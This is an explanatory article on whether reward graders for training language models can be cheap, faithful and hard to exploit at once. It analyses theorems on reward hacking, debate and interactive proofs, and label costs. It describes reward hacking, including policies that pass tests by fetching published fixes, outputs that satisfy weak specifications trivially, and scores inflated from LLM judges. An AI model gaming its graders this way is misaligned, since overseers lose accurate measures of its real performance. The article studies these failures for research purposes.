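# Can a reward signal be cheap, faithful and hard to exploit at once?

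## The claim and its terms

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned from a large body of text, to improve them at tasks such as mathematics, programming and conversation. The scores come from a grader (many papers write "verifier"), which can be a program, another model or a person. *The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, argues that most graders have only two of the three properties developers want: low cost at scale, fidelity to what people intend, and resistance to exploitation by a model that is learning to score well.

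### How a score changes a model

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a task, it produces outputs with certain probabilities. In each round of training, the policy makes several complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and the grader gives each rollout a score, called a label. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make rollouts like the high-scoring ones more probable and rollouts like the low-scoring ones less probable.

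*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for one task and subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. The difference, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that rollout.

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a push of +1.73 and each failure a push of −0.58. If all 16 earn the same score, the policy learns nothing from that task. The calculation uses only the scores, so a bad rollout mistakenly given a 1 gets the same push as a good one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader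 accepts, including mistakes.

The loop needs many labels. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run with 16 rollouts per question, 32 questions per step and 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored rollouts. At five minutes each, scoring them would take one person more than 200 years of full-time work. The run relied instead on simple rules, such as comparing a final answer with a known one. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

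### One function, five graders

For example, someone might ask for a function that sorts a list of customer records by surname. Without saying so, they also want the function to keep every record and put accented names where staff will look for them, and they want code that a colleague can maintain. The true reward is how well an output meets both the stated and unstated requirements. Graders supply a proxy reward, which is a score that stands in for the true reward.

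Suppose the policy writes a short, tidy function that is wrong. The function stores each customer's record under their surname, so a second Smith's record overwrites the first.

A **test suite** runs the function on prepared inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The faulty function passes unless those inputs include two customers with the same surname. This is a false positive, a bad output that the grader accepts. Tests also produce false negatives, good outputs that the grader rejects, for instance when a test requires one order for the two Smiths although the task didn't specify one. The Qwen Team found tests in its own training data with typing errors hard-coded as the expected output.

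A **learned reward model** is a neural network that predicts which of two outputs people, or another AI, would prefer. Developers train it on pairs of outputs labelled with a preference, and it can then score any output. Guo and colleagues trained one on 66,000 pairs. To label them, they had an earlier model compare each pair four times in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. Such a network does not run the code it scores, so if tidy code usually won in its training pairs, the faulty sorting function may well score high. Guo and colleagues did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had seen policies exploit them and retraining them takes a lot of computation.

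An **LLM judge** is a general language model instructed to score an output, often against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A good judge would probably find the missing Smith if the rubric included the line "no record is lost". Without that line, whether the judge notices depends largely on how closely it reads. The judge may also accept a code comment such as "duplicates are handled" without checking it.

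A **human rater** can run the function on real customer data, notice that a customer is missing, and object to faults that nobody had listed. This takes working time. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that longer outputs cost more to evaluate, and that raters may need a model's help to find the errors on tasks near the limit of expertise.

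A **formal proof checker** verifies a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, a "requires" clause states what must be true of the inputs and an "ensures" clause states what must then be true of the output, as *SpecRL* (2026) explains. An obvious "ensures" clause for the sorting task is that the surnames in the result are in alphabetical order. The faulty function satisfies this, since the surviving records are in order. So does a function that returns an empty list. Ruling out both requires a second clause, that the result contains exactly the records that went in. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a similar gap in real training, where a specification required only a result of zero or more, which a model could meet by returning a constant.

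With tests, rubrics and specifications, then, the fate of the missing Smith hangs largely on whether somebody foresaw the problem and wrote it down.

### Three properties and how to measure them

**Cost per label** is a share of the cost of building the grader plus the cost of running it once. If building costs *B*, the grader serves *N* labels, and one run costs *r*, then the cost per label is *B*/*N* + *r*. *N* can be small when a grader serves only one question. In the run that Guo and colleagues describe, training passed over the questions about 1.6 times with 16 rollouts each, which gives about 26 labels per question. A test suite that cost $50 to write for a single question would add nearly $2 to every label in such a run, even if running it were free. A learned reward model spreads its building cost over every task it scores, while for a human rater almost all of the cost is *r*. The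 evidence for cost per label is wages, invoices and the price of computing.

**Faithfulness** is how closely the proxy reward agrees with the true reward on ordinary outputs, meaning outputs from a policy that was not trained on this grader's rewards. To measure it, researchers fix a set of such outputs, obtain a trusted judgment of each (from experts, a panel of stronger models or a much larger test suite) and count how often the grader agrees. The agreement rate alone can make a grader look better than it is. If nine outputs in ten are bad, a grader that rejects everything agrees with the trusted judgments 90% of the time. Careful studies therefore report the error rates on good and bad outputs separately, or combine them into Youden's J, the acceptance rate on good outputs minus the acceptance rate on bad ones, which is zero for a grader that rejects everything. The trusted judgments also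 contain errors, and Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) complain that studies seldom report them in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 graders for robots.

**Exploitability** is how much true reward a policy loses when it is trained to raise the proxy reward. Reward hacking is raising the proxy in ways that leave the true reward flat or lower it. The only way to find out how much of it will occur is to run the training, since no fixed set of outputs can show it. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the policy before and after training, with both the grader it trained on and a panel of graders it never trained on, then dividing the panel's gain by the grader's. If the grader's score rises from 0.40 to 0.80 and the panel's from 0.40 to 0.50, the ratio is 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the apparent progress shows up in the panel's scores. A negative ratio means that the panel's score fell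 while the grader's rose. The panel is also a proxy, so the ratio is only as reliable as the panel. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the trained policy's outputs got inflated scores from the reference judge as well.

Measuring a grader's faithfulness on ordinary outputs takes fewer resources than measuring its robustness during training, but can't replace it. Suppose two graders each accept 5% of bad outputs. One errs at random, while the other accepts anything that contains a certain comment, which 5% of bad outputs happen to contain. The two are equally faithful on ordinary outputs. In training, a policy can't target the random errors, but it can learn to write the comment every time, and the second grader will then accept nearly everything. Errors like the second grader's, which depend on a feature of the task or the output, are called systematic. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their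 survey that accuracy before training is weak evidence of robustness during training. For graders that compare outputs with a reference answer, however, they call the drift in error rates a hypothesis.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both measurements for the same two LLM judges. On a model's ordinary answers to medical and science questions, the weaker judge agreed with the majority of a reference panel 76–82% of the time and the stronger one 92%. The experimenters then trained a policy against each judge. Under the weaker judge, the proxy reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, that policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained against the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

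Here the more faithful judge was also harder to exploit, but two judges are weak evidence for a general rule. Gupta and Joshi report a contrary case, in which a checklist judge did worse than specialized reward models on a standard accuracy benchmark but trained better policies.

### What the Qwen Team claimed

The Qwen Team calls the three properties scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A signal is scalable if it is cheap to produce at the scale that training requires, which is measured by cost per label. A robust signal holds up both on odd or hostile inputs and under pressure from a policy that keeps getting stronger. Exploitability measures how far the signal fails under that pressure. "Most existing approaches satisfy only two" of the three, according to the paper, which gives three cases.

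| Grader | Scalable? | Faithful? | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No: they cover a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| LLM judges | Yes | Yes | No: a strengthening model can exploit them |
| Human expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

The word "relatively" matters here, since the paper's own training runs include a model that passed tests by fetching published fixes. The row on LLM judges makes sense only if faithfulness and exploitability are measured separately. A judge that gives high scores to worthless outputs at the end of training is hardly faithful to anyone's intent at that point, but it may still have been faithful on the outputs it saw at the start.

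The list omits two of the five sources, learned reward models and formal proof checkers. The paper discusses learned reward models elsewhere, as graders that score any number of outputs at negligible cost but compress people's intent into a static, lossy copy, which a stronger policy then exploits. They are therefore cheap, but neither faithful nor hard to exploit. The paper's treatment of ordinary users fits the pattern less easily. It describes their feedback as the most faithful signal and a relatively robust one, and it proposes to collect that feedback on a large scale, which seems to give it all three properties. In practice, the team used an LLM to extract approval and disapproval from what users wrote, so a model did part of the grading.

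The paper is about coding agents, and it sets no threshold at which a grader counts as scalable, faithful or robust. Whether a grader has one of these properties therefore depends partly on the threshold the reader chooses.

### Three readings of the claim

The paper's wording supports claims of quite different strength, and evidence that bears on one may be worthless for another.

On the **descriptive** reading, the claim is about the graders people have built so far. The phrase "most existing approaches" fits this reading, as does the remark that a grader with all three properties "remains missing". A counterexample would be a grader already in use that costs little enough for millions of labels, agrees with careful experts about as well as they agree with one another, and still does so on the outputs of a policy that has trained against it. One counterexample would not refute a claim about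 "most" graders, but counterexamples from several common kinds of task would. The description could also be wrong because it overrates existing graders. For example, LLM judges would have only one of the properties, rather than two, if they turned out to match people's intentions poorly even on ordinary outputs.

On the **frontier** reading, among the best graders available at a given time, getting more of one property means giving up some of another. In its conclusion, the Qwen Team describes "an inherent tension" and careful trade-offs. Wan and colleagues reached a similar view from robotics, where they found that a grader's credibility falls as its availability rises. By availability they mean how cheap, early and frequent its verdicts are, and by credibility, how informative a high score is about the task. They call having both "costly", which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible.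 Their evidence is a comparison of four broad families of grader, with no common numerical scale for credibility, and they treat faithfulness and resistance to gaming as one property.

A frontier would be refuted by a single reward source that beat all the others on cost, faithfulness and exploitability together, at the same date and on the same tasks. Improving a poorly made grader at no extra cost would not refute it. When the Qwen Team rewrote the instructions for a judge of whole code repositories, the judge's rank agreement with the repositories' own tests (on a scale from −1 to 1) rose from 0.379 to 0.473 with the same model doing the judging. That shows only that the earlier instructions hadn't made full use of the model. A new and better model would not refute the frontier either, since progress can move the whole frontier outward.

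The **impossibility** reading holds that no grader could ever have all three properties. The Qwen Team writes that a perfect verifier "is not a realistic target", that reward hacking is inevitable under sustained optimization toward an imperfect objective, and that no fixed reward function stays effective as policies grow stronger. It cites a theorem of computability theory in a footnote as support. In *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) make a related claim about a different set of three properties, arguing that no design for training on human feedback can maximize representativeness, tractability and robustness at once.

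A single working grader with all three properties would refute this reading, provided it worked on tasks as open-ended as those the claim covers. Supporting the reading is harder, because examples of flawed graders don't show that every grader must be flawed. That would take a proof whose assumptions match real training. The meaning of "perfect" also matters. Even if a proof showed that every proxy loses some true reward under enough optimization pressure, a proxy might lose only 1% of it, which most developers would happily accept.

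The Qwen Team's own remedy is to keep rebuilding the grader as the policy improves. A claim about fixed reward functions does not apply to such a grader, but the grader's cost per label must include the rebuilding.

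## Theorems: what they rule out and what they allow

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* does not prove that a reward signal can't be cheap, faithful and hard to exploit at once. It cites *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) on the inevitability of reward hacking, and Rice's theorem on perfect verifiers. Neither result involves cost, and neither rules out a grader that loses very little true reward.

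### Hackable and unhackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. If *J*(π) is the average true reward of a policy π, and *J̃*(π) is its average proxy reward, this means there are two policies, π and π′, such that *J̃*(π′) > *J̃*(π) but *J*(π′) < *J*(π). If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

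Some proxies are unhackable in uninteresting ways. A "trivial" proxy gives every policy the same average reward, so there is nothing to learn from it. An "equivalent" proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Whether a proxy can be useful and imperfect yet never mislead depends on which policies are possible.

In the earlier sorting function example, suppose the policy can write only three programs and no two customers in the test suite have the same surname.

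| Program | True reward | Test result | Probability before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Function that loses the second Smith | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Function that crashes | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

If a policy must always write the same program, there are only three policies, which write the correct function, the faulty one and the crashing one. The tests give the correct and faulty functions the same score and the crashing one a lower score. They never score a worse program above a better one, so they are unhackable for these policies.

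However, language models choose their outputs at random. The policy in the last column averages 0.62 in true reward and 0.70 on the tests. A policy that always writes the faulty function averages higher on the tests, at 1.00, but lower in true reward, at 0.20. The same tests are therefore hackable once a policy can choose its outputs at random.

Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that if the set of possible policies contains an open set, any non-trivial unhackable proxy is equivalent to the true reward. A set of policies is open if one can slightly change any member policy's probabilities in any direction without leaving the set.

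A policy's average reward is a weighted sum, the reward of each output times its probability. Such a sum has the same slope everywhere, so the true reward and the proxy each have a single direction of steepest increase. If these directions differ, some change in the probabilities raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Because the set of policies is open, a small enough change stays inside it, and the policies before and after the change are a hackable pair. This can be avoided only if the two directions coincide, in which case the proxy and the true reward rank every policy alike. In tasks with many steps, the weights are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Skalse and colleagues show that these visit counts also fill an open set, so the same argument applies.

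It doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones, since both sets contain open sets. The condition is so strict that a pass/fail grader can't meet it unless the true reward also has just two levels, because a good program and a slightly better one both pass.

For a finite list of policies, however, useful, imperfect, unhackable proxies exist, provided the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. One way to construct such a proxy is to change the true reward gradually towards a reward that reverses one of its preferences. Just before the reversal, the two policies tie, and the reward function at that moment is unhackable. The tests in the example contain such a tie. Skalse and colleagues required only that the list include two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this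 by adding the condition about the line. With exactly two policies, whose visit counts always lie on one line, a proxy must either tie them, which makes it trivial, rank them correctly, which makes it equivalent, or reverse them, which makes it hackable.

Even on a finite list, a change in the true reward can make an unhackable proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each clean room as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores a clean attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above a clean kitchen.

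Neither theorem applies neatly to real language models. Their policies vary continuously, but even a trillion adjustable numbers can't set the probability of every word in every possible context independently, so the policies a network can reach don't fill an open set. For infinite sets without an open subset, Skalse and colleagues give one example with a useful unhackable proxy and one without. The first example offers little reassurance, because the sorting example needed only two policies, and a network could come close to both.

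The open-set theorem ties exploitability to imperfect faithfulness and has no term for cost. A free test suite and a panel of experts at $1,000 a verdict are equally hackable if both are imperfect. By this standard, human review would not count as "robust", though the Qwen Team rates it that way. A grader that was cheap and exactly right would also be hard to exploit.

The theorem also leaves open whether training will find the exploit, since it establishes only that a bad pair of policies exists. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts pairs even when training would never discover the better policy, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. It also counts any loss of true reward, even one of 0.0001. The Qwen Team's word "inevitable" is much stronger than the theorem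 supports.

### Hacking relative to a starting point

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of a reasonable proxy that useful graders might meet. A proxy is reasonable if its scores have a correlation *r* above zero with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, so an improvement that is merely disappointing doesn't count.

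In the sorting example, *r* is about 0.87 under the starting probabilities, so the tests are a reasonable proxy. They are still hackable, because a policy that always writes the faulty function gets a perfect test score while its true reward falls from 0.62 to 0.20. A policy that always writes the correct function also gets a perfect test score, so the tests alone don't determine which of these policies training will reach.

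Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

(true gain) / σ ≥ (1/*r*) × [ (proxy gain) / σ̃ − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²) ]

Here σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For tasks with a single output, it is the sum over all outputs of (new probability)² / (old probability), minus 1. It grows quickly when a rare output becomes common.

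Suppose training eliminates the crashing function and leaves the other two in their old ratio of six to one. The test score rises by 0.30 and χ² is 0.43, so the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.18. The actual gain is 0.27. If training instead leaves only the faulty function, χ² is 9 and the formula no longer guarantees any gain.

The correlation *r* measures faithfulness on ordinary outputs, so the formula connects the two properties that the previous section treated separately. The more faithful the grader is at the start, the further a policy can safely move from its starting point. An unfaithful grader can also be safe if the policy stays near that point, but then the policy can't learn much. If the new policy does something that the base policy never did, the guarantee no longer holds.

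The experiments published with the theorem are consistent with this. In a traffic simulation that used average speed as a proxy for short journeys, self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move faster. In all five environments tested, unrestrained training on the proxy produced a policy with less true reward than the base policy. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the true reward fell from −73 to −599, while training with a penalty for moving away from the base policy raised it to −48. For a chatbot, with a larger reward model's score used as the true reward, the score was 16.4 before training, 9.2 after training without the penalty and 16.9 with it. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength they tried, which a developer who has only the proxy couldn't do.

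### The trilemma of human feedback

Sahoo and colleagues do put a form of cost into their impossibility claim, which concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their three properties have formal definitions:

- **Representativeness**: the learned reward model's estimate of a policy's value is within ε of the average value that the whole population would assign to it.
- **Tractability**: the number of labels and the amount of computing grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.
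- **Robustness**: the population's average value for the policy stays above a minimum with probability at least 1 − δ, when someone draws a perturbation at random from a set that includes poisoned data, hostile inputs and changes in use.

They argue for the trilemma by giving up each property in turn. Developers who want tractability and robustness recruit about a thousand similar annotators who agree with one another, so they capture a narrow range of values. Developers who want representativeness and tractability collect labels from many groups, which lets in saboteurs, and corrupting about 5% of the annotations destroys robustness. Developers who want representativeness and robustness must optimize for every person under the worst perturbation, and the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe the context.

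The argument about annotators describes current practice, but doesn't show that a more varied pool would have to fail. Sahoo and colleagues don't derive the 5% figure. Only the argument about exponential work could amount to an impossibility proof, and it doesn't follow from the definitions. Representativeness is defined in terms of an average, which can be estimated from a sample. If values lie between 0 and 1, about 18,000 people chosen at random are enough to estimate a given policy's average value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Robustness is defined in terms of random perturbations, but the argument requires a policy to withstand the worst one, which is much harder. Finding a policy that does well under both definitions may still be difficult. They say they prove that it is, but they give only an informal statement and "complexity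 sketches".

The trilemma resembles the Qwen Team's claim in outline, but even a complete proof of it would give that claim no real support, because the properties are different. Representativeness is about whose values count, and a grader can match the intent of the one person who set a task without representing anyone else. Tractability here requires only a polynomial bound, which can still be too expensive in practice, so it doesn't imply a low cost per label. Robustness to poisoned data and shifting use isn't the same as robustness to a policy that trains against the grader.

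### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property of a program's behavior, rather than its text, that some programs have and others lack, such as sorting every list correctly. It shows that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly, in finite time, whether the program has that property.

The proof shows that a perfect checker for sorting programs could also determine whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Given a program *P*, we can write a function that first runs *P*, discards its output and then sorts a list correctly. This function sorts correctly only if *P* stops, so the checker's result would reveal whether *P* stops.

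The Qwen Team writes that the theorem "independently supports" its claim, but graders used in training have an easier task in several ways. They stop a program after a time limit. Whether a program sorts every list of up to ten given names within ten seconds is decidable, since one could try every list. Graders also don't have to be right every time, and a checker that is wrong about one program in a billion doesn't contradict the theorem. A grader doesn't have to pass every correct program either. It can require a proof along with the code and reject any program without a valid one, as formal proof checkers do. It will then reject some correct programs but accept none that violate the specification.

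The theorem also doesn't distinguish between checkers that use little computation and those that use a lot, since no amount of computation makes an undecidable property decidable. And it assumes an exact definition of the property to check. The Qwen Team's main worry is that people can't fully state what they want, which would be just as serious a problem if every property of every program were decidable.

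### A check with all three properties

There is at least one kind of task for which a grader can be cheap, faithful and hard to exploit. Suppose a policy must multiply two large matrices, *A* and *B*, and it submits an answer *C*. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes about *n*³ multiplications for matrices with *n* rows and columns. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way to check the answer:

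1. Choose a column of *n* random zeros and ones, *x*.
2. Compute *Bx*, and then *A*(*Bx*).
3. Compute *Cx*, and accept the answer if the two results match.

This takes about 3*n*² multiplications. When *n* is 1,000, that is 3 million instead of a billion.

The results always match if *C* is correct, and match at most half the time if it is wrong. Suppose *C* is wrong, and let *D* be the difference between the true product and *C*. Then *D* has a non-zero entry in some row *i* and column *j*. The wrong answer passes only if *Dx* is zero in every row, including row *i*. With the other entries of *x* fixed, switching the *j*th between 0 and 1 changes row *i* of *Dx* by a non-zero amount, so at most one of the two choices makes it zero.

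For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the policy submits 51 in place of 50. With *x* = (1, 0), both products give (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With *x* = (0, 1), the true product gives (22, 50) and the submitted one gives (22, 51). Two of the four possible choices of *x* expose the error.

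Twenty independent tests accept a wrong answer with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For *n* = 1,000, they take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number needed to recompute the product. In a training run with 5.3 million rollouts, like the one Guo and colleagues describe, about five answers would be accepted even if all of them were wrong. Those errors are random, so a policy can't learn to produce them.

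All this depends on keeping *x* hidden until the policy has submitted its answer. If the policy had access to *x* = (1, 0) beforehand, it would need to get only the first column right. The check would also become exploitable if the developer reused the same twenty columns throughout training, or if the policy could read the grader's memory.

Freivalds' check shows that the three properties are not inherently incompatible. It does not refute the Qwen Team's claim about coding agents, because "code that a colleague can maintain", unlike a matrix product, has no exact definition.

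### Interactive proofs and debate

Complexity theorists have extended this sort of check to a wide range of computations. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a much weaker verifier. An honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim, but the verifier will very probably reject a false one whatever the prover does. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) recounts the most famous result, Adi Shamir's theorem of 1992. It shows that a verifier with only polynomial time can check the outcome of any computation that needs a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, even if running it would take exponentially long. The verifier does this by questioning a prover that has unlimited computing power. Later "doubly-efficient" proofs also keep the prover's work polynomial.

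These methods assume that the verifier has an exact mathematical description of the computation, but human judgement has no such description. Suppose a model drafts a contract with 1,000 clauses, and the contract is bad because a lawyer would reject one of them. If the verifier shows the lawyer 20 clauses at random, the chance of including the bad one is 2%. Freivalds' trick works because a single wrong entry affects many random combinations of entries, but a lawyer can't judge a random combination of clauses. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that no interactive proof with a single prover can work for every computation that consults a black box such as the lawyer's judgement.

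In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers before a human judge. The opposing model, having read the whole contract, can point to the bad clause, so the lawyer needs to read only that clause. In theory, debate covers the same class of problems as Shamir's theorem. Unlike the theorem, it also applies when the computation consults human judgement.

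According to Chen and colleagues, debate assumes that training gives both models a proper incentive to debate, that the models are equally able, and that one of them is truthful. The last assumption reflects the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the 2018 version, the honest model might also need an exponential number of steps to make its case, which no real model could manage.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed that last requirement. For a task that takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory, their basic protocol needs about *T* log *T* steps from the debaters and about *S* log *T* from the judge. The number of human judgements is constant, however long the task is. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. However, the models must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that people could check in full, given enough time and care.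 The theorem doesn't cover answers that a model reaches by intuition, without such reasoning. It also treats human judgement as the truth. It allows for judgements that vary at random, but if people consistently prefer a flattering clause to a sound one, a perfect debate will produce the flattering one.

A constant number of human judgements per label is still too expensive for a run with millions of rollouts. Developers would have to use human judges for a small share of the debates and a model for the rest, which brings back the problems of LLM judges.

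Theorists have also found that when a debate breaks a large claim into smaller ones, a dishonest debater can hide a flaw in the argument so well that the honest one can't find it, even knowing that the conclusion is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem of "obfuscated arguments". One model, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true instead of locating the flaw. The paper's guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning roughly that very small changes in those probabilities must not change the conclusion.

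Chen and colleagues use a similar condition to do without the second model. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. The verifier can then spot-check the answers that a prover reports. If more than 1% of them are false, a random sample of 300 will include a false one about 95% of the time. The contract with one fatal clause isn't robust in this sense. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, though the result then depends on several times as many human answers. Some of their protocols also assume that a cheating prover has limited computing power.

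### Judges no better than the model they grade

Interactive proofs and debate save human effort by giving the judge an easier job than the policy has. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied what happens when the two jobs are about equally hard. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model answers correctly. Expert labels are expensive, and an LLM judge's scores are almost free but may be biased. The developer can let the judge score a huge number of answers, pay experts to label a small random sample, and use the sample to correct the judge's average:

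estimate = (judge's average on the large set) + (average of expert score minus judge's score on the small sample)

Dorner and colleagues prove that, when scores are either right or wrong, no unbiased method can beat a refined version of this correction. With unlimited judge scores, the refined version makes each expert label worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the truth. They also show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model is right. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

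This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it is judging. Say the model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge also errs on 100 of them. In the best case, the judge catches all of the model's errors, and its own errors are all false alarms. It then flags 200 answers, half of them wrongly. The developer doesn't know that proportion in advance, and it can differ from one model to the next, so experts have to check. In this example ρ² is 0.44, and 556 expert labels are as useful as 1,000 would be without the judge. If the judge also misses some of the model's errors, it saves fewer expert labels.

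Real models stayed within the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, it never reached two with GPT-4 as judge. Even a judge that usually agrees with the truth is bound by the theorem if the model it judges is at least as accurate. In one demonstration, Dorner and colleagues used the answers of GPT-4, which was right 84% of the time, to mark a series of progressively better versions of a stronger model. This ranked the versions in reverse order, because each improvement replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and some of those wrong answers had matched GPT-4's own.

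The limit disappears when judging an answer is much easier than producing one. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could let one expert label replace up to 20, and Freivalds' check needs no expert labels at all. The theorem also applies only to measuring a model, not to training it. Training with a judge whose errors are random can still improve a policy, as experiments with deliberate grading errors confirm.

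But a developer who trains against a judge has to find out whether the rising scores are real, and Dorner and colleagues give a lower bound on how many expert labels that can take. While the judge is clearly better than the policy, the developer can learn a lot from a few expert labels. Once the policy is as good as the judge, an unbiased measurement needs at least half as many expert labels as it would with no judge at all. This proves a link between cost and faithfulness for tasks that are as hard to judge as to do, and it supports the frontier reading for those tasks more directly than either result the Qwen Team cites.

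## Price records: what a label costs from each source

The cost per label, *B*/*N* + *r*, spreads the building cost *B* over *N* labels and adds the running cost *r*. Developers pay some building costs once, such as training a reward model, and others for every new task, such as writing tests. It helps to separate the two:

cost per label = *B*/*N* + *b*/*k* + *r*

*B* now covers only the one-time costs, *b* is the building cost per task, and *k* is the number of labels each task yields. A longer run always lowers *B*/*N*, but it lowers *b*/*k* only if the policy attempts the same tasks more often, because each new task has its own building cost.

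### People

A human label costs the rater's hourly pay multiplied by the time it takes, so simple judgments are cheap. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of about 8 cents per label when crowd workers paid £9 an hour checked TikTok comments for hate speech.

Choosing the better of two chatbot answers usually costs more. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, each choice took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 per choice, based on crowd wages from a 2022 project. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the 2026 price at $1 or more per label, and sometimes over $10 per prompt. For *RAVEL* (2026), writing experts earned $10 for scoring nine texts, or $1.11 per score.

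Professional judgment costs several times as much. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed 51 practising lawyers, who took a median of 1.92 minutes to choose between two pieces of legal work and 4.73 minutes to score one against a rubric. Many of the lawyers worked for free, so the study valued their time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how it recruited them. At $125 an hour, a comparison costs $4.00 and a rubric score $9.85. At $1,000, they cost $32 and $79.

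All these prices are for one person's judgment. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) used three graduates per comparison, at $35 an hour each, which triples the cost of a label.

### Models

Companies that sell access to LLMs charge by the token, a word or part of a word, so the price of a judgment depends mainly on how much the model reads and writes. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch had three of the cheaper commercial models make about 5,000 judgments, each on a single rubric criterion, for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). A thousand judgments cost $0.37 with GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.84 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and about $4.10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. At these prices, scoring one output on ten criteria, one at a time, would cost between 0.4 and 4 cents.

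Longer outputs cost more to judge. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes training a therapy chatbot on 17,920 simulated conversations, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. The judge read about 5,700 tokens per conversation and wrote about 1,000. Judging cost $576, or 3.2 cents per label, out of roughly $700 for the whole run. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, judging one report with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost 27 cents.

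A developer can also run the judge on its own graphics processors (GPUs). In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), training took 8.8 hours on four GPUs without a judge and 11.7 hours on five GPUs with one. The paper reports this as a 33% increase in time, but total GPU-hours rose by 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5.

A learned reward model is much cheaper to run because it writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two commercial models that work in a similar way. One of them, Perplexity's Decider, cost $0.02 per million tokens, or $0.00004 to score a 2,000-token output. *PAIR* (2026) describes a design that uses even less compute, a small add-on that reuses numbers the policy has already computed. It takes about 0.2 milliseconds per label, so 20,000 labels take a few seconds, compared with 2.8 GPU-hours for an LLM judge.

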